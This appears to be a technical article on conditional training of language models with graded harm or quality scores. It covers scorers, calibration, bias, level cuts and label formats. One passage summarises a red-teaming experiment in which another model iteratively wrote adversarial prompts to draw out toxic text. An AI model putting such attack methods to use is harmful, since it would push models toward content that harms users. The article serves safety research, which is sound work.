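# Setting behavior thresholds after training by conditioning language models on graded scores

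## Why a good-or-bad tag fixes the threshold before training

Conditional training trains a language model to predict text given a label that describes it. The label might record the website a passage came from, its style, or how harmful a classifier judged it to be. After training, a developer puts a label at the start of the input, and the model continues with the kind of text that had that label in the training data. The method dates from the late 2010s, when researchers used it to control attributes such as style and sentiment.

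Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) described an early application of label conditioning to harmful text during pretraining in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They labeled text as good or bad using a numerical threshold they chose before training. A developer who later wants a stricter or more lenient threshold cannot get it from such a model by changing the label, because the label records only which side of the original threshold the text fell on.

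### Next-token training, scorers and control tokens

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it generates text by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the training text as probable as possible. For a text x with n tokens, the quantity to maximize is

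log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the developer applies this objective to a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is a shorter phase that follows, usually on a smaller and more carefully selected set.

This objective favors imitating whatever the data contain. Internet text contains insults, private details, falsehoods and social prejudice, and Korbak (2024) points out in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that a model fitting such text well will tend to reproduce them.

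A developer who wants to treat harmful text differently first needs a scorer to find it. A scorer is a classifier, a judge model or a human process that gives each text a number. For instance, a toxicity classifier takes a comment and returns the probability that it is toxic. The threshold is the score that separates acceptable from unacceptable text under the developer's current standard. Some papers use a harm score, which rises as the text gets worse, and others use a reward (a term from reinforcement learning), which rises as the text gets better. Reversing the sign converts one into the other.

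Conditional training writes the outcome of the scoring into the training data. A control token goes in front of each text. It can be a special vocabulary item, a number or a short phrase. The objective is then to

maximize log p(text | label)

summed over the training data. The model still trains on the bad text and can still pick up facts and grammar from it. But its predictions now depend on the control token, so the habit of insulting people goes with the token that marks insults.

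Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a small example of the difference this makes. Suppose the training data come from Wikipedia and Reddit. An ordinary model has no label to go on and must infer the source from the preceding text, so its prediction is an average over the two possibilities:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) × p(source | context)

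The last factor depends only on the context, so whoever writes the context controls it. A few Reddit-like sentences can lead the model to write like Reddit. If the developer supplies the source as an input, the prediction no longer depends on that factor. The same applies to harm. A rude prompt is evidence that rude text follows, but a label from the developer can in principle override that evidence.

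Korbak describes conditional training as conditioning in the sense of probability theory. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | good) ∝ p(text) × p(good | text)

Here p(text) is how common the text is in the training data, and p(good | text) is the probability that a text like this carries the "good" token. Asking the model for "good" text therefore reweights the training distribution by that probability.

### The method of Korbak and colleagues

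Korbak and colleagues split each document into segments, by sentence for prose and by line for code. A scorer gave each segment a reward R. They put a "good" token before the segment if R was at least a threshold t, and a "bad" token otherwise. Tagging every segment worked substantially better than labeling whole documents, as earlier work had usually done. They left the token off a random 1% of the sentences, which slightly improved general ability and made behavior only negligibly worse. Then they pretrained a model from scratch on the resulting text.

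The control tokens are part of the text, so the model learned to predict them too. The full objective is the log probability of the whole sequence of control tokens and segments, which is the sum of one term for each control token and one term, log p(segment | its control token, earlier text), for each segment. At deployment, the researchers started each generation with "good". The model could in principle generate "bad" partway through and continue accordingly, so they set the probability of "bad" to zero.

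The method was tried on three tasks. The table gives scores and thresholds on the harm scale, where higher is worse. The rewards are the negatives of these values.

| Task | Scorer | Score of a segment | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | Detoxify, a toxic-comment classifier | Probability that the sentence is toxic | 0.00056 |
| Avoiding personal information | Scrubadub, a detector of names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items | Detected items per character | 0 |
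| Following Python style | pycodestyle, a checker for the PEP8 style guide | Violations per character | 0 |

These thresholds are strict. On the toxicity task, a sentence counted as good only if the classifier put its chance of being toxic below about 1 in 1,800. On the other two tasks, a single phone number or misplaced space was enough for the "bad" token, and a line of code with one violation got the same token as an equally long line with five.

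The model had the architecture and size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. For toxicity and personal information, the tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a public collection of text. For Python style, they came from 1.5 million files on GitHub.

The researchers compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other ways of using the same rewards. Filtering drops documents whose average reward is below t and trains on the rest, repeated to reach the same number of tokens. Unlikelihood training keeps all the text but lowers the probability of tokens in segments below t. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution to training by exp(R/β), where β sets how much the reward matters. Advantage-weighted regression does much the same after subtracting the model's own running estimate of the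 reward. Both regression methods use graded rewards, but only as weights during training, so the finished model gives a developer no input for requesting a higher or lower reward.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 unprompted samples from each model and scored them with the scorer used in training. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about thirteen times lower. The worst samples improved by a similar factor, and the conditional model's scores were still falling when training ended. The same classifier labeled the data and graded the output, so these figures would not reflect any toxicity it failed to detect.

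Filtering came first or second on behavior in every task, and it beat conditional training on Python style. The two regression methods improved only slightly on ordinary pretraining. Unlikelihood training worked well for toxicity but much less well for the other two tasks.

The researchers also tested the models against adversarial prompts. Another language model, InstructGPT, wrote prompts likely to draw out bad behavior, building on the most effective ones over ten rounds. The best toxicity prompts against the ordinary model produced responses with an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the best ones against the conditional model. Unlikelihood training did better still on toxicity. But for every method the average score kept rising from round to round with no clear plateau, so the "good" token made bad output rarer under attack but did not rule it out.

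On capability, their main measure was how far each model's output distribution lay from that of GPT-3, a far more capable model with 175 billion parameters (for code they used a 12-billion-parameter Codex model). Conditional training gave the best trade-off between this distance and behavior on toxicity, and on the other two tasks no rival method beat it on both counts at once. Filtering paid the largest capability penalty of all the methods on personal information and Python style. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that the models took after fine-tuning, the averages were close:

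| Pretraining method | GLUE average, toxicity models | GLUE average, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |

Most of these gaps are about as large as the spread between repeated runs, so they support little more than the claim that conditional training does little harm to performance here. The exception was HumanEval, a test of writing working programs, where the conditional model did worse than ordinary pretraining. Only filtering closed the gap, on the measure that allows a hundred attempts per problem. Filtering thus looks harmless on this test even though it looks harmful by distance from Codex, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the distance measure.

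Korbak and colleagues concluded that developers should use human preferences from the start of pretraining, which in their experiments worked better than adding them in later fine-tuning. Their numbers are now outdated because they come from a model that was very small even in 2023. Conditioning has since been used in far larger training runs, including one in which Castillo and colleagues trained a model of about 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, counting repeats.

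### Why the threshold cannot move afterwards

A developer can have good reasons to change t after training. Korbak argues in his thesis that nobody has complete information about human preferences at the start, and that much of the evidence comes from testing models that are already partly aligned. Standards also vary with the setting. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post about the 2023 paper, gives the example of sexual or otherwise risqué text, which some corporate users cannot have at all and other users specifically want.

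If a developer scores texts for harm from 0 to 1 and tags those below 0.5 as "good", a text scoring 0.05 and one scoring 0.45 both get the "good" token. Suppose the developer decides after training that anything above 0.2 is unacceptable. They now need to request texts like the first without getting texts like the second, but they can only request "good" or "bad", and "good" covers both.

Bayes' rule shows how complete the loss is. The scorer and the threshold together determine the token, so p(good | text) equals 1 for both texts. Call them A and B. The factor cancels, and

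p(A | good) / p(B | good) = p(A) / p(B)

Asking a model for "good" text leaves the ratio of mild to borderline text the same as in the training data. Suppose the "good" tag covers scores up to 0.5, but the developer now wants to rule out everything above 0.2. In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of the text scores below 0.2, 6% scores between 0.2 and 0.5, and 4% scores above 0.5. A model that has learned its labels perfectly will respond to "good" by dropping only the last 4%. Text scoring between 0.2 and 0.5 then makes up 6 parts in 96, or 6.25%, of its output, which is slightly more than the 6% that a model trained without labels would produce.

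Loosening the standard fails in the same way. If the developer now accepts scores up to 0.7, a text at 0.6 has become acceptable, but it shares the "bad" token with a text at 0.95, so requesting "bad" brings back both kinds of text. The scorer gave the two texts different scores, but the comparison with t reduced each score to a single bit, and only that bit went into training.

The forum post suggests raising or lowering the probability of a control token during generation instead of forcing or banning it outright. A lighter penalty on "bad" makes the model cross the threshold more often, but the threshold stays at 0.5. The post also proposes monitoring the probability that the model gives to a bad-behavior token as a warning. This probability could roughly reflect the score, since a real model is never perfectly sure of the label and may be less sure about a text at 0.45 than about one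 at 0.05. But training does nothing to preserve that difference. Both texts are labeled "good", and the objective only rewards predicting the right label, so a model that gets better at this should become equally confident about the two.

Filtering also fixes the threshold before training. A model trained on all text scoring below 0.5 has no way to tell texts at 0.05 from texts at 0.45, so the developer cannot request a stricter threshold afterward. Loosening the threshold is a bigger problem, because the model never saw the text above 0.5. Changing the threshold in either direction means training another model on differently filtered data, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) did with versions of C4, a large web corpus, to study toxicity filtering. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) also repeats a warning from earlier work that removing unsafe text can leave a model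 unable to deal with unsafe input.

They also tested an output filter, which sampled continuations from the model until one scored below 0.01 for toxicity. If none did within a fixed number of attempts, the filter returned the least toxic one. A developer can change this threshold at any time because it isn't part of the model. However, the scorer has to run during deployment, and strict thresholds require more samples.

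In conditional training, changing the threshold requires another training run. To see how the threshold t affected the trade-off between behavior and capability in their 2023 paper, Korbak and colleagues had to train separate models for different values of t, and they tuned the learning rate and batch size again for each configuration. Assigning new tokens to segments that already have scores is trivial, and, as they note, even running the scorer takes little compute compared with pretraining. Castillo and colleagues describe a related problem they call "pre-committing", in which a developer who labels a few traits and later wants to control another has to start the whole process again. They use the term for the choice of traits, but fixing a threshold before training commits the developer in the same way.

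Some later work on safer pretraining still uses labels without grades. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) marks unsafe segments with a single special token, inserted at random positions amounting to 5% of the segment's length, and leaves safe text unmarked, so the label still gives only one bit per segment. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports lower toxicity from conditioning its model on the web address of English Wikipedia. A web address can stand in for a cleaner style of writing, but web addresses aren't ordered from mild to severe, so a developer can't use them to adjust a threshold.

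The forum post acknowledges that binary tags put "sharp edges on fuzzy phenomena" and suggests bands of intensity as an easy extension. The developer would divide the scores into ordered intervals, or levels, and give each level its own control token. The texts at 0.05 and 0.45 would then carry different tokens, so the model would have the information it needs to treat them differently. Testing whether it does so reliably would require experiments with more than two tokens. Can graded labels let the developer choose t at deployment instead of before training? A standard can also change in what it counts as harmful, not only in how much harm it allows. Can a developer later change the meaning of a token that the model has already learned?

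## Scoring the text and dividing the scores into levels

Before training a model with graded labels, a developer has to decide what the scorer should measure, how much text gets a single score, how many levels to use and where to put the cuts between them. These choices determine which thresholds the developer can request later.

### What the score measures

Many toxicity classifiers return a probability, which people can easily mistake for a measure of how bad the text is. A well-known example is Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the conversation. According to documentation quoted in a question on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment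 toxic. The score doesn't measure how strongly they would object.

The filters on Google's Gemini models also block text according to its probability of being unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference between probability and severity with the sentences "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might have a higher probability of being unsafe, but a developer might consider the second more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that return both a probability score and a severity score for each category of harm.

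Suppose nine in ten readers object to a mild swearword, but only three in ten recognize a coded threat and object to it, so the swearword scores 0.9 and the threat scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 rules out the swearword but allows the threat. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 rules out both, along with any harmless text that a quarter of readers dislike. No threshold on this score can rule out the threat and allow the swearword, because the swearword scores higher. Adding more levels doesn't help, since levels keep the order of the scores.

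Perspective also has a Severe Toxicity score, but it too is a probability, namely that a reader would find the text severely toxic. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) uses the ordinary toxicity score instead, because earlier studies found that most Severe Toxicity values are close to zero.

Human raters can grade severity directly. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants labeled 53% of a dataset as "not toxic", 39% as "slightly" or "moderately" toxic and 8% as "very" or "extremely" toxic. They disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, so a single severity grade often hides disagreement among raters. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) preserves this disagreement by predicting what share of raters would choose each of three severity levels for a cyberbullying comment.

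To turn such a distribution into one score, the developer assigns a value to each level. With values of 0, 1 and 2, a comment that every rater puts in the middle level averages 1, and so does a comment that divides the raters evenly between the two extremes. If the developer raises the top level's value to 5, the second comment's average rises to 2.5 and the first stays at 1. Choosing the values is a policy decision about how much a minority's strong objection should count.

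Quality scores need the same care. A common kind of quality classifier learns to distinguish a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a text x the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where the two probabilities describe how common x is in each collection. A score of 0.9 means that the text is nine times as common in the trusted collection as on the web. When the researchers trained models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of web text, benchmark results generally improved, but the models often became worse at predicting the trusted collection itself. They conclude that the score has more to do with similarity of style or subject than with a general property of quality. A developer who divides it into levels is therefore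 grading how characteristic a text is of the chosen collection.

### Calibration and bias

A probability score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that raters judge about 30% of the texts with a toxicity score of 0.3 to be toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treat Perspective scores as probabilities because Perspective's developers calibrated them with isotonic regression. This method uses human-labeled examples to fit a curve that never falls, mapping the classifier's raw output to the observed frequency.

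Calibration on one kind of text may not hold on another. Perspective was trained on comments from Wikipedia, *The New York Times* and other news sites, while a pretraining corpus also contains novels, code and research abstracts. Suppose 10% of the comments in the calibration set were toxic, as were half of those scoring 0.5. A score of 0.5 was then nine times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones, because there were nine times as many harmless comments. If only 1% of the pretraining corpus is toxic, and a score of 0.5 is still nine times as common in toxic text, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are 0.01 × 9 to 0.99 × 1, a probability of about 8%.

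New human labels can correct for this. To estimate how many toxic comments people post online, *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) collected a separate calibration sample for each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. A developer could do the same for each major source in a training corpus. If the corrected probability always rises with the score, texts within a source keep their order, but the score that corresponds to a given probability changes.

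Gehman and colleagues also compared Perspective with their own judgments, and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents but only 80% of 100 texts generated by GPT-2. The correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. Developers use the scorer both to label training data and to grade model output, so they can't rely on its agreement with human judgment on web text alone. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, justify using only Perspective by citing another study's correlation of 0.97 with human evaluation. With reported correlations as far apart as 0.65 and 0.97, developers have good reason to run the comparison on their own text.

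Some errors affect particular groups. Gehman and colleagues cite findings that toxicity detectors give inflated scores to text in African American English and to harmless mentions of a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. In one comparison, a moderation rule would have caught four times as many German tweets as English translations of them.

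Conditional training can build such errors into the control tokens. If harmless text in a dialect often falls in the upper levels, requesting the lowest level also means requesting less of that dialect.

Thresholds don't transfer between scorers either. The usual threshold for Detoxify, the classifier Korbak and colleagues used, is 0.6, while *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) lists 0.5 for two other classifiers trained on overlapping sets of comments. Korbak and colleagues set their threshold far lower. Text just below it is toxic as rarely as the score implies only if Detoxify is well calibrated at the very bottom of its scale, and checking that would take thousands of human labels.

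### How much text gets one score

A developer can score a whole document, a sample (a stretch of fixed length that fits into the model's input) or a shorter segment such as a sentence. Prabhumoye and colleagues scored samples of 2,000 tokens. They first tested scoring whole documents and averaging the scores of smaller pieces, and the methods ranked the documents differently. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.085 as a whole, 0.205 as the average of 2,000-character pieces and 0.243 as the average of 5,000-character pieces, so a threshold of 0.2 would label it differently depending on whether it was scored whole or in pieces. Among ten documents, it had the fifth-lowest score when scored whole and the eighth-lowest when scored in 5,000-character pieces.

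Averaging also hides short harmful passages. If nine segments score 0.02 and a tenth scores 0.9, the average is 0.108, and the document can get the same level as one that is slightly rude throughout. Taking the highest segment score avoids this, but then one bad sentence determines the label of a long, otherwise harmless document. Gehman and colleagues found that even within a sentence, toxicity is usually concentrated in one half. Scoring smaller segments puts the label closer to the harmful words.

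Smaller segments, however, have less context. "You should do it" can be encouragement or incitement, depending on the preceding sentence. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* gives its language-model judges the earlier comments in a thread along with the comment being rated, whereas the classifiers in *"You" Is Not Toxic* receive only the comment. Developers can likewise score training text one segment at a time while showing the scorer the text that came before.

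The unit of text being scored should also resemble the outputs the threshold will apply to. A 2,000-token passage may contain one insult among many harmless paragraphs, while a 20-token reply may contain only the insult. The same cutoff score can therefore set different standards in training and deployment.

### The number of levels and the position of the cuts

A developer can place a threshold exactly only at a cut between levels. Every text within a level has the same label, so moving the threshold inside a level has the same problem as moving it inside the "good" tag. More levels allow finer choices, but each level has fewer examples, and scorer errors put more texts in the wrong level. If two scores for the same passage typically differ by 0.05, levels 0.05 wide will separate many texts by chance.

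Prabhumoye and colleagues published a histogram of Perspective scores for a pretraining corpus of 339 billion tokens. Of its samples, 34.59% scored below 0.1, 73.6% below 0.2, and 4.14% at or above 0.5. Their filtering experiments show that 8.07% scored at or above 0.4 and, by implication, 14.94% at or above 0.3. The table applies these percentages to one million samples and compares two ways of dividing them into five levels.

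| Level | Equal-width range | Samples | Equal-frequency range | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.2 | 736,000 | 0 to a cut below 0.1 | 200,000 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 183,300 | Up to a cut between 0.1 and 0.2 | 200,000 |
| 3 | 0.4 to 0.6 | At least 39,300 | Up to another cut between 0.1 and 0.2 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 0.8 | At most 41,400 with level 5 | Up to a cut between 0.2 and 0.3 | 200,000 |
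| 5 | 0.8 to 1 | At most 41,400 with level 4 | From that cut to 1 | 200,000 |

Equal-frequency levels give the model plenty of examples of each label, but three of the four cuts fall below 0.2, where few developers would need fine distinctions. The top level starts between 0.2 and 0.3 and contains all 41,400 samples scoring 0.5 or higher, along with 158,600 that score below 0.5. A developer with a threshold at 0.5 can exclude the top level, but this also rules out a lot of acceptable text. If the developer includes it, about a fifth of the text in that level is over the threshold.

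These cuts also depend on the corpus. In BookCorpus2, a collection of books, 18% of the samples scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 0.1% in NIH ExPorter, a collection of research abstracts. Adding more fiction would raise the scores in the top fifth of the corpus, so "level 5" would describe a harsher set of texts.

Equal-width levels have fixed boundaries, but most of the data fall into the first level. The top two levels share at most 41,400 samples, and the published figures don't show how many of these are in level 5. Five levels also can't express a threshold at 0.5, which falls in the middle of level 3. Ten levels of width 0.1 would have a boundary there, but the upper five would average about 8,300 samples each. This scarcity is most serious in small datasets, since 4.14% of the full corpus is about 7 million samples.

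A third option is to start from the thresholds that the developer might want later. For example, cuts at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 produce these levels:

| Score range | Samples per million |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 345,900 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 390,100 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 114,600 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 108,000 |
| 0.5 or higher | 41,400 |

This scheme lets the developer set a threshold at any of the four cuts, and its smallest level still has more than 40,000 examples. However, the developer has to anticipate the possible thresholds. For example, a developer who might later accept scores up to 0.7 also needs a cut at 0.7. Policy-based cuts therefore work best when laws, customer requirements or past decisions give some idea of where the standard could move.

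High and low levels may also differ in ways other than harm. Because so many high-scoring samples come from books, a model could learn to associate the top label with fiction. A developer could check for this risk by comparing the mix of sources in each level, then choose training examples so that the same sources appear across levels.

### Pointwise and pairwise scoring

Perspective scores each text on its own, which is called pointwise scoring. A language model can also do this if the developer gives it a rubric. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate documents on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, and then give an overall grade, all on a scale from 1 to 5. If the judge's output didn't follow the required format, they retried up to three times before discarding the document.

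Pointwise grades tend to bunch together when the documents are similar. In a carefully selected fine-tuning set, for example, a judge may give most documents a 4, and no choice of cuts can then separate the better 4s from the worse ones. Cui and colleagues therefore had the judge compare documents in pairs. Each document was compared seven times, and the two documents in a pair were shown in random order because a judge can favor whichever comes first. The judge picked the document that would be more valuable for training or declared a tie, which counted as half a win for each.

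They then turned the results into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each document i a strength γᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(γᵢ) / (exp(γᵢ) + exp(γⱼ))

Two documents of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. A strength difference of 1 gives the stronger document a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A win over a strong document therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two documents that were never compared directly can still be ranked through the documents both were compared with.

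Cui and colleagues divided the documents into five levels, with cuts at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles of the strengths. They didn't tune these cuts, and the resulting labels gave slightly better average benchmark results than the pointwise labels. To score harm, a developer would instead ask which of two texts is worse.

Pairwise scoring takes more compute than scoring each document separately. If each document appears in seven comparisons, a million documents require 3.5 million comparisons, and the judge processes each document seven times instead of once. The strengths are also only relative. Adding the same number to all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so a strength of zero has no fixed meaning, and the worst 15% of a harmless dataset may be acceptable. A developer who needs an absolute threshold can include texts that people have already judged to be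 just acceptable or just unacceptable, and see where they rank.

Pointwise scoring is therefore more practical for a large and varied corpus, while pairwise scoring suits a small set in which most grades are the same. Both depend on how the judge interprets what it is grading. Cui and colleagues warn that their pointwise scores may be inconsistent across subjects, and that their general rubric probably rewarded conventional-looking code over good code.

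### Keeping the raw scores

A developer who trains only on levels should still store the score behind each label, because the exact scores can't be recovered from the levels. With the scores, the developer can compare different cuts before training, correct the calibration afterward, or select examples for fine-tuning when the standard changes. The scores also take up little space. The corpus of Prabhumoye and colleagues contains about 170 million samples, and at four bytes per score, all the scores take up less than 700 megabytes.

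Training on raw scores can work less well than training on levels. When Prabhumoye and colleagues put two-decimal scores in the labels instead of two fixed values, toxicity fell much less.

When a judge model scores the text, the probability it gives to each possible grade is worth storing. Two documents may both have 4 as their most likely grade but differ in how much probability the judge gives to 3 and 5. Their average grades, weighted by these probabilities, can then separate them without pairwise comparisons. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* gets distributions like these from the probabilities of the tokens that stand for each severity level.

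The scorer's version, the date and the exact boundaries of each scored passage belong in the same record, because commercial scorers change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the existing outputs in HELM, a public benchmark of language models, with a later version of Perspective, and the ranking of the models by toxicity changed.

A scorer can also be discontinued. Perspective API will shut down after December 31, 2026, and its operators won't offer direct support for migrating to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 29 papers that used it to filter training data. Developers who used it for labels can score a sample with both Perspective and a new scorer before the shutdown, then use the paired scores to convert the old cutoffs to the new scorer's scale.

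### Testing a scorer before training

The most important test is to compare the scores with human ratings of text from the training corpus. A random sample would contain very little harmful text, so the developer should draw equally from each score range, as Gehman and colleagues did when they took 25,000 sentences from each of four ranges for their set of prompts. Raters should judge how severe the text is as well as whether they object to it. If severity doesn't rise from one level to the next, the developer can't use the levels to set a threshold on severity, even if the probabilities are well calibrated.

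Sample size limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. If raters object to 10% of 200 texts from one level, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. Distinguishing a level with 10% objectionable text from one with 12% would take several thousand ratings.

For scorers that predict a distribution over severity levels, *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* uses two measures of error. With pₖ as the predicted share for level k and qₖ as the share of human raters who chose it, they are

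Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)²

log score = −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

Lower Brier scores and log scores are better. Suppose raters split 50%, 30% and 20% across three levels. A prediction of 70%, 20% and 10% has a Brier score of 0.06 and a log score of 1.12. A prediction of 100% for the first level has a Brier score of 0.38, but its log score is infinite because it gives no probability to levels that half the raters chose. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* replaces such zeros with one in a billion, which makes the log score about 10.4. That number depends mostly on the replacement value, so the Brier score is the safer measure for a judge that often returns zeros.

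A good average can hide errors in one part of the corpus, so the developer should repeat the comparison for each language, dialect and major source. The developer can check languages directly by comparing the scores of a text and its translation, as Nogara and colleagues did. To check for bias against particular groups, the developer can replace one identity term with another in an otherwise identical sentence and see whether the score changes.

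The developer can score a sample of texts again with slightly different passage boundaries, or with the comparison order reversed for a pairwise judge, and count how many texts change level. If many texts move across the cut between two levels, the developer can merge those levels. If the cut marks a likely threshold, the developer can keep it and average several scores for the texts near it, which is a better use of compute than scoring the whole corpus again.

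## Choosing what each label tells the model

Once each text has a score, the developer has to choose the form of its control token and decide whether the label should name the level the score falls in or a limit the score meets. The second choice matters most for lenient thresholds, where the developer wants to allow borderline text without asking for it.

### Tokens, numbers, phrases and embeddings

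A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each item, or token, in its vocabulary. The simplest way to label graded scores is to add a new token for each level. Each label then takes up only one position in the text, but its embedding starts out with no meaning. Nothing places level 3 between levels 2 and 4, so the model has to learn the order from the texts that follow each token. The developer also has no token for a value between two levels. They could give the model the average of two embeddings, but it wasn't trained on such inputs.

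A number written as text uses vocabulary the model already knows. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 instructions and responses. A reward model trained on human preferences scored each response, and the researchers rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They wrote each score, with one decimal place, between the instruction and the response. When testing the model, they requested a score of 5.0, although most training responses scored between −2.5 and 2.5.

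This worked well for helpfulness. On 160 test prompts, GPT-4 gave the model's responses an average grade of 7.06. The average was 6.45 for ordinary fine-tuning and 7.02 for PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on scores for its own new responses. Human raters also ranked the conditional model and the PPO model about equal, ahead of the rest. The raters didn't judge whether the responses were true.

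Hu and colleagues also requested other scores from the same model. When asked how to improve time management skills, it gave a numbered list of advice at 5.0, replied with a short question at 0.0, and wrote about Python code for differential equations at −5.0. The reward model presumably gives its lowest scores to irrelevant responses, so requesting a very low score produced an irrelevant answer rather than a slightly less helpful one. An extreme score is only useful if the developer knows what sort of text receives it.

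Numbers also make it easy to request several scores at once. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with scores for qualities such as harmlessness and helpfulness, each written to one decimal place after its own marker. In a test with a single score, outputs scored higher when the requested score was higher. Changing two requested scores could also trade harmlessness for helpfulness. The trade-off was unclear when the two scores were strongly correlated (0.60 in one test), apparently because the outputs changed with one requested score but not the other. A developer who labels text for both insults and general toxicity could have the same problem.

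### How tokenizers split decimals

A tokenizer may split a number into several tokens. Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open-weight GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). 3.85 can therefore become either "3", "." and "85" or "3", ".", "8" and "5", as Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*.

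How the tokenizer splits a score affects what the model can learn about neighboring scores. If each digit is a token, all labels from 0.80 to 0.89 share an 8, so examples of one can help the model learn the others. But 0.79 and 0.80 differ in both decimal digits, even though they are as close in value as 0.80 and 0.81. If "79" and "80" are single tokens, the model has to rely on what it has already learned about these numbers or learn each label's meaning separately.

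A model could also confuse the order of labels with different numbers of decimal places, such as 0.9 and 0.11. Language models sometimes treat 9.11 as larger than 9.9, an error that *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) attributes largely to tokenization. Writing every label to the same number of places (0.90 and 0.11) removes this source of confusion. A developer can also avoid the decimal point by multiplying the scores by 10 or 100 and rounding them to whole numbers.

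### What the comparisons show

A phrase such as "medium-high" gives the model some information about order from the start, because the model learned how people use "medium" and "high" in pretraining. The model may also respond sensibly to phrases that weren't in any training label. However, "medium-high" doesn't correspond to an exact score, so a developer who needs a precise threshold can use a full sentence that combines the familiar words with a number.

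The last option feeds the score into a small additional network that turns it into an embedding. The network accepts any score, including 0.83 when the training data contained only 0.82 and 0.84. If the embedding changes smoothly with the score, the model should treat 0.83 much like 0.82 and 0.84. But the model has to learn how to use this new input, and smoothness doesn't guarantee sensible behavior outside the range of training scores.

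Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared several of these forms in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on responses scored for toxicity and on Python programs scored for efficiency. Each toxicity result is the highest score among five responses to a prompt, averaged over all prompts. The efficiency score runs from 0 to 1, and a program that fails its tests gets 0.

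| Form of label | Average maximum toxicity (lower is better) | Code efficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned embedding of the raw score | 0.179 | 0.485 |
| Raw score as text, two decimal places | 0.168 | 0.506 |
| One special token for each of five levels | 0.134 | 0.650 |
| Sentence giving the range of one of five levels | 0.129 | 0.662 |

Both ways of using raw scores did worse than fine-tuning on only the best quarter of the data, without labels. That baseline scored 0.139 for toxicity and 0.563 for efficiency. Li and colleagues blame the small number of examples for each score. Their toxicity dataset had 85,000 responses, so each of five equal levels had about 17,000, while two-decimal labels divided the same responses among up to 101 values. The embedding result comes from one design trained on a small dataset, so it doesn't rule out learned embeddings in general.

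Finer labels can help in a different way during pretraining, where data are less scarce. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on web documents that each had a score for educational value. Rounding the scores to three levels gave an average of 46.6 on nine benchmarks, about the same as the 46.7 of a model without labels. Multiplying the scores by ten and rounding down gave 47.3, and this model matched the unlabeled model's 100-billion-token performance after only 60 billion tokens.

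However, Fan and colleagues left the label empty when they tested the models. Their results show that finer labels helped the models learn, but not that the models could produce text with a requested score. Prabhumoye and colleagues did test requests after pretraining, and found that two-decimal labels worked less well than two fixed values.

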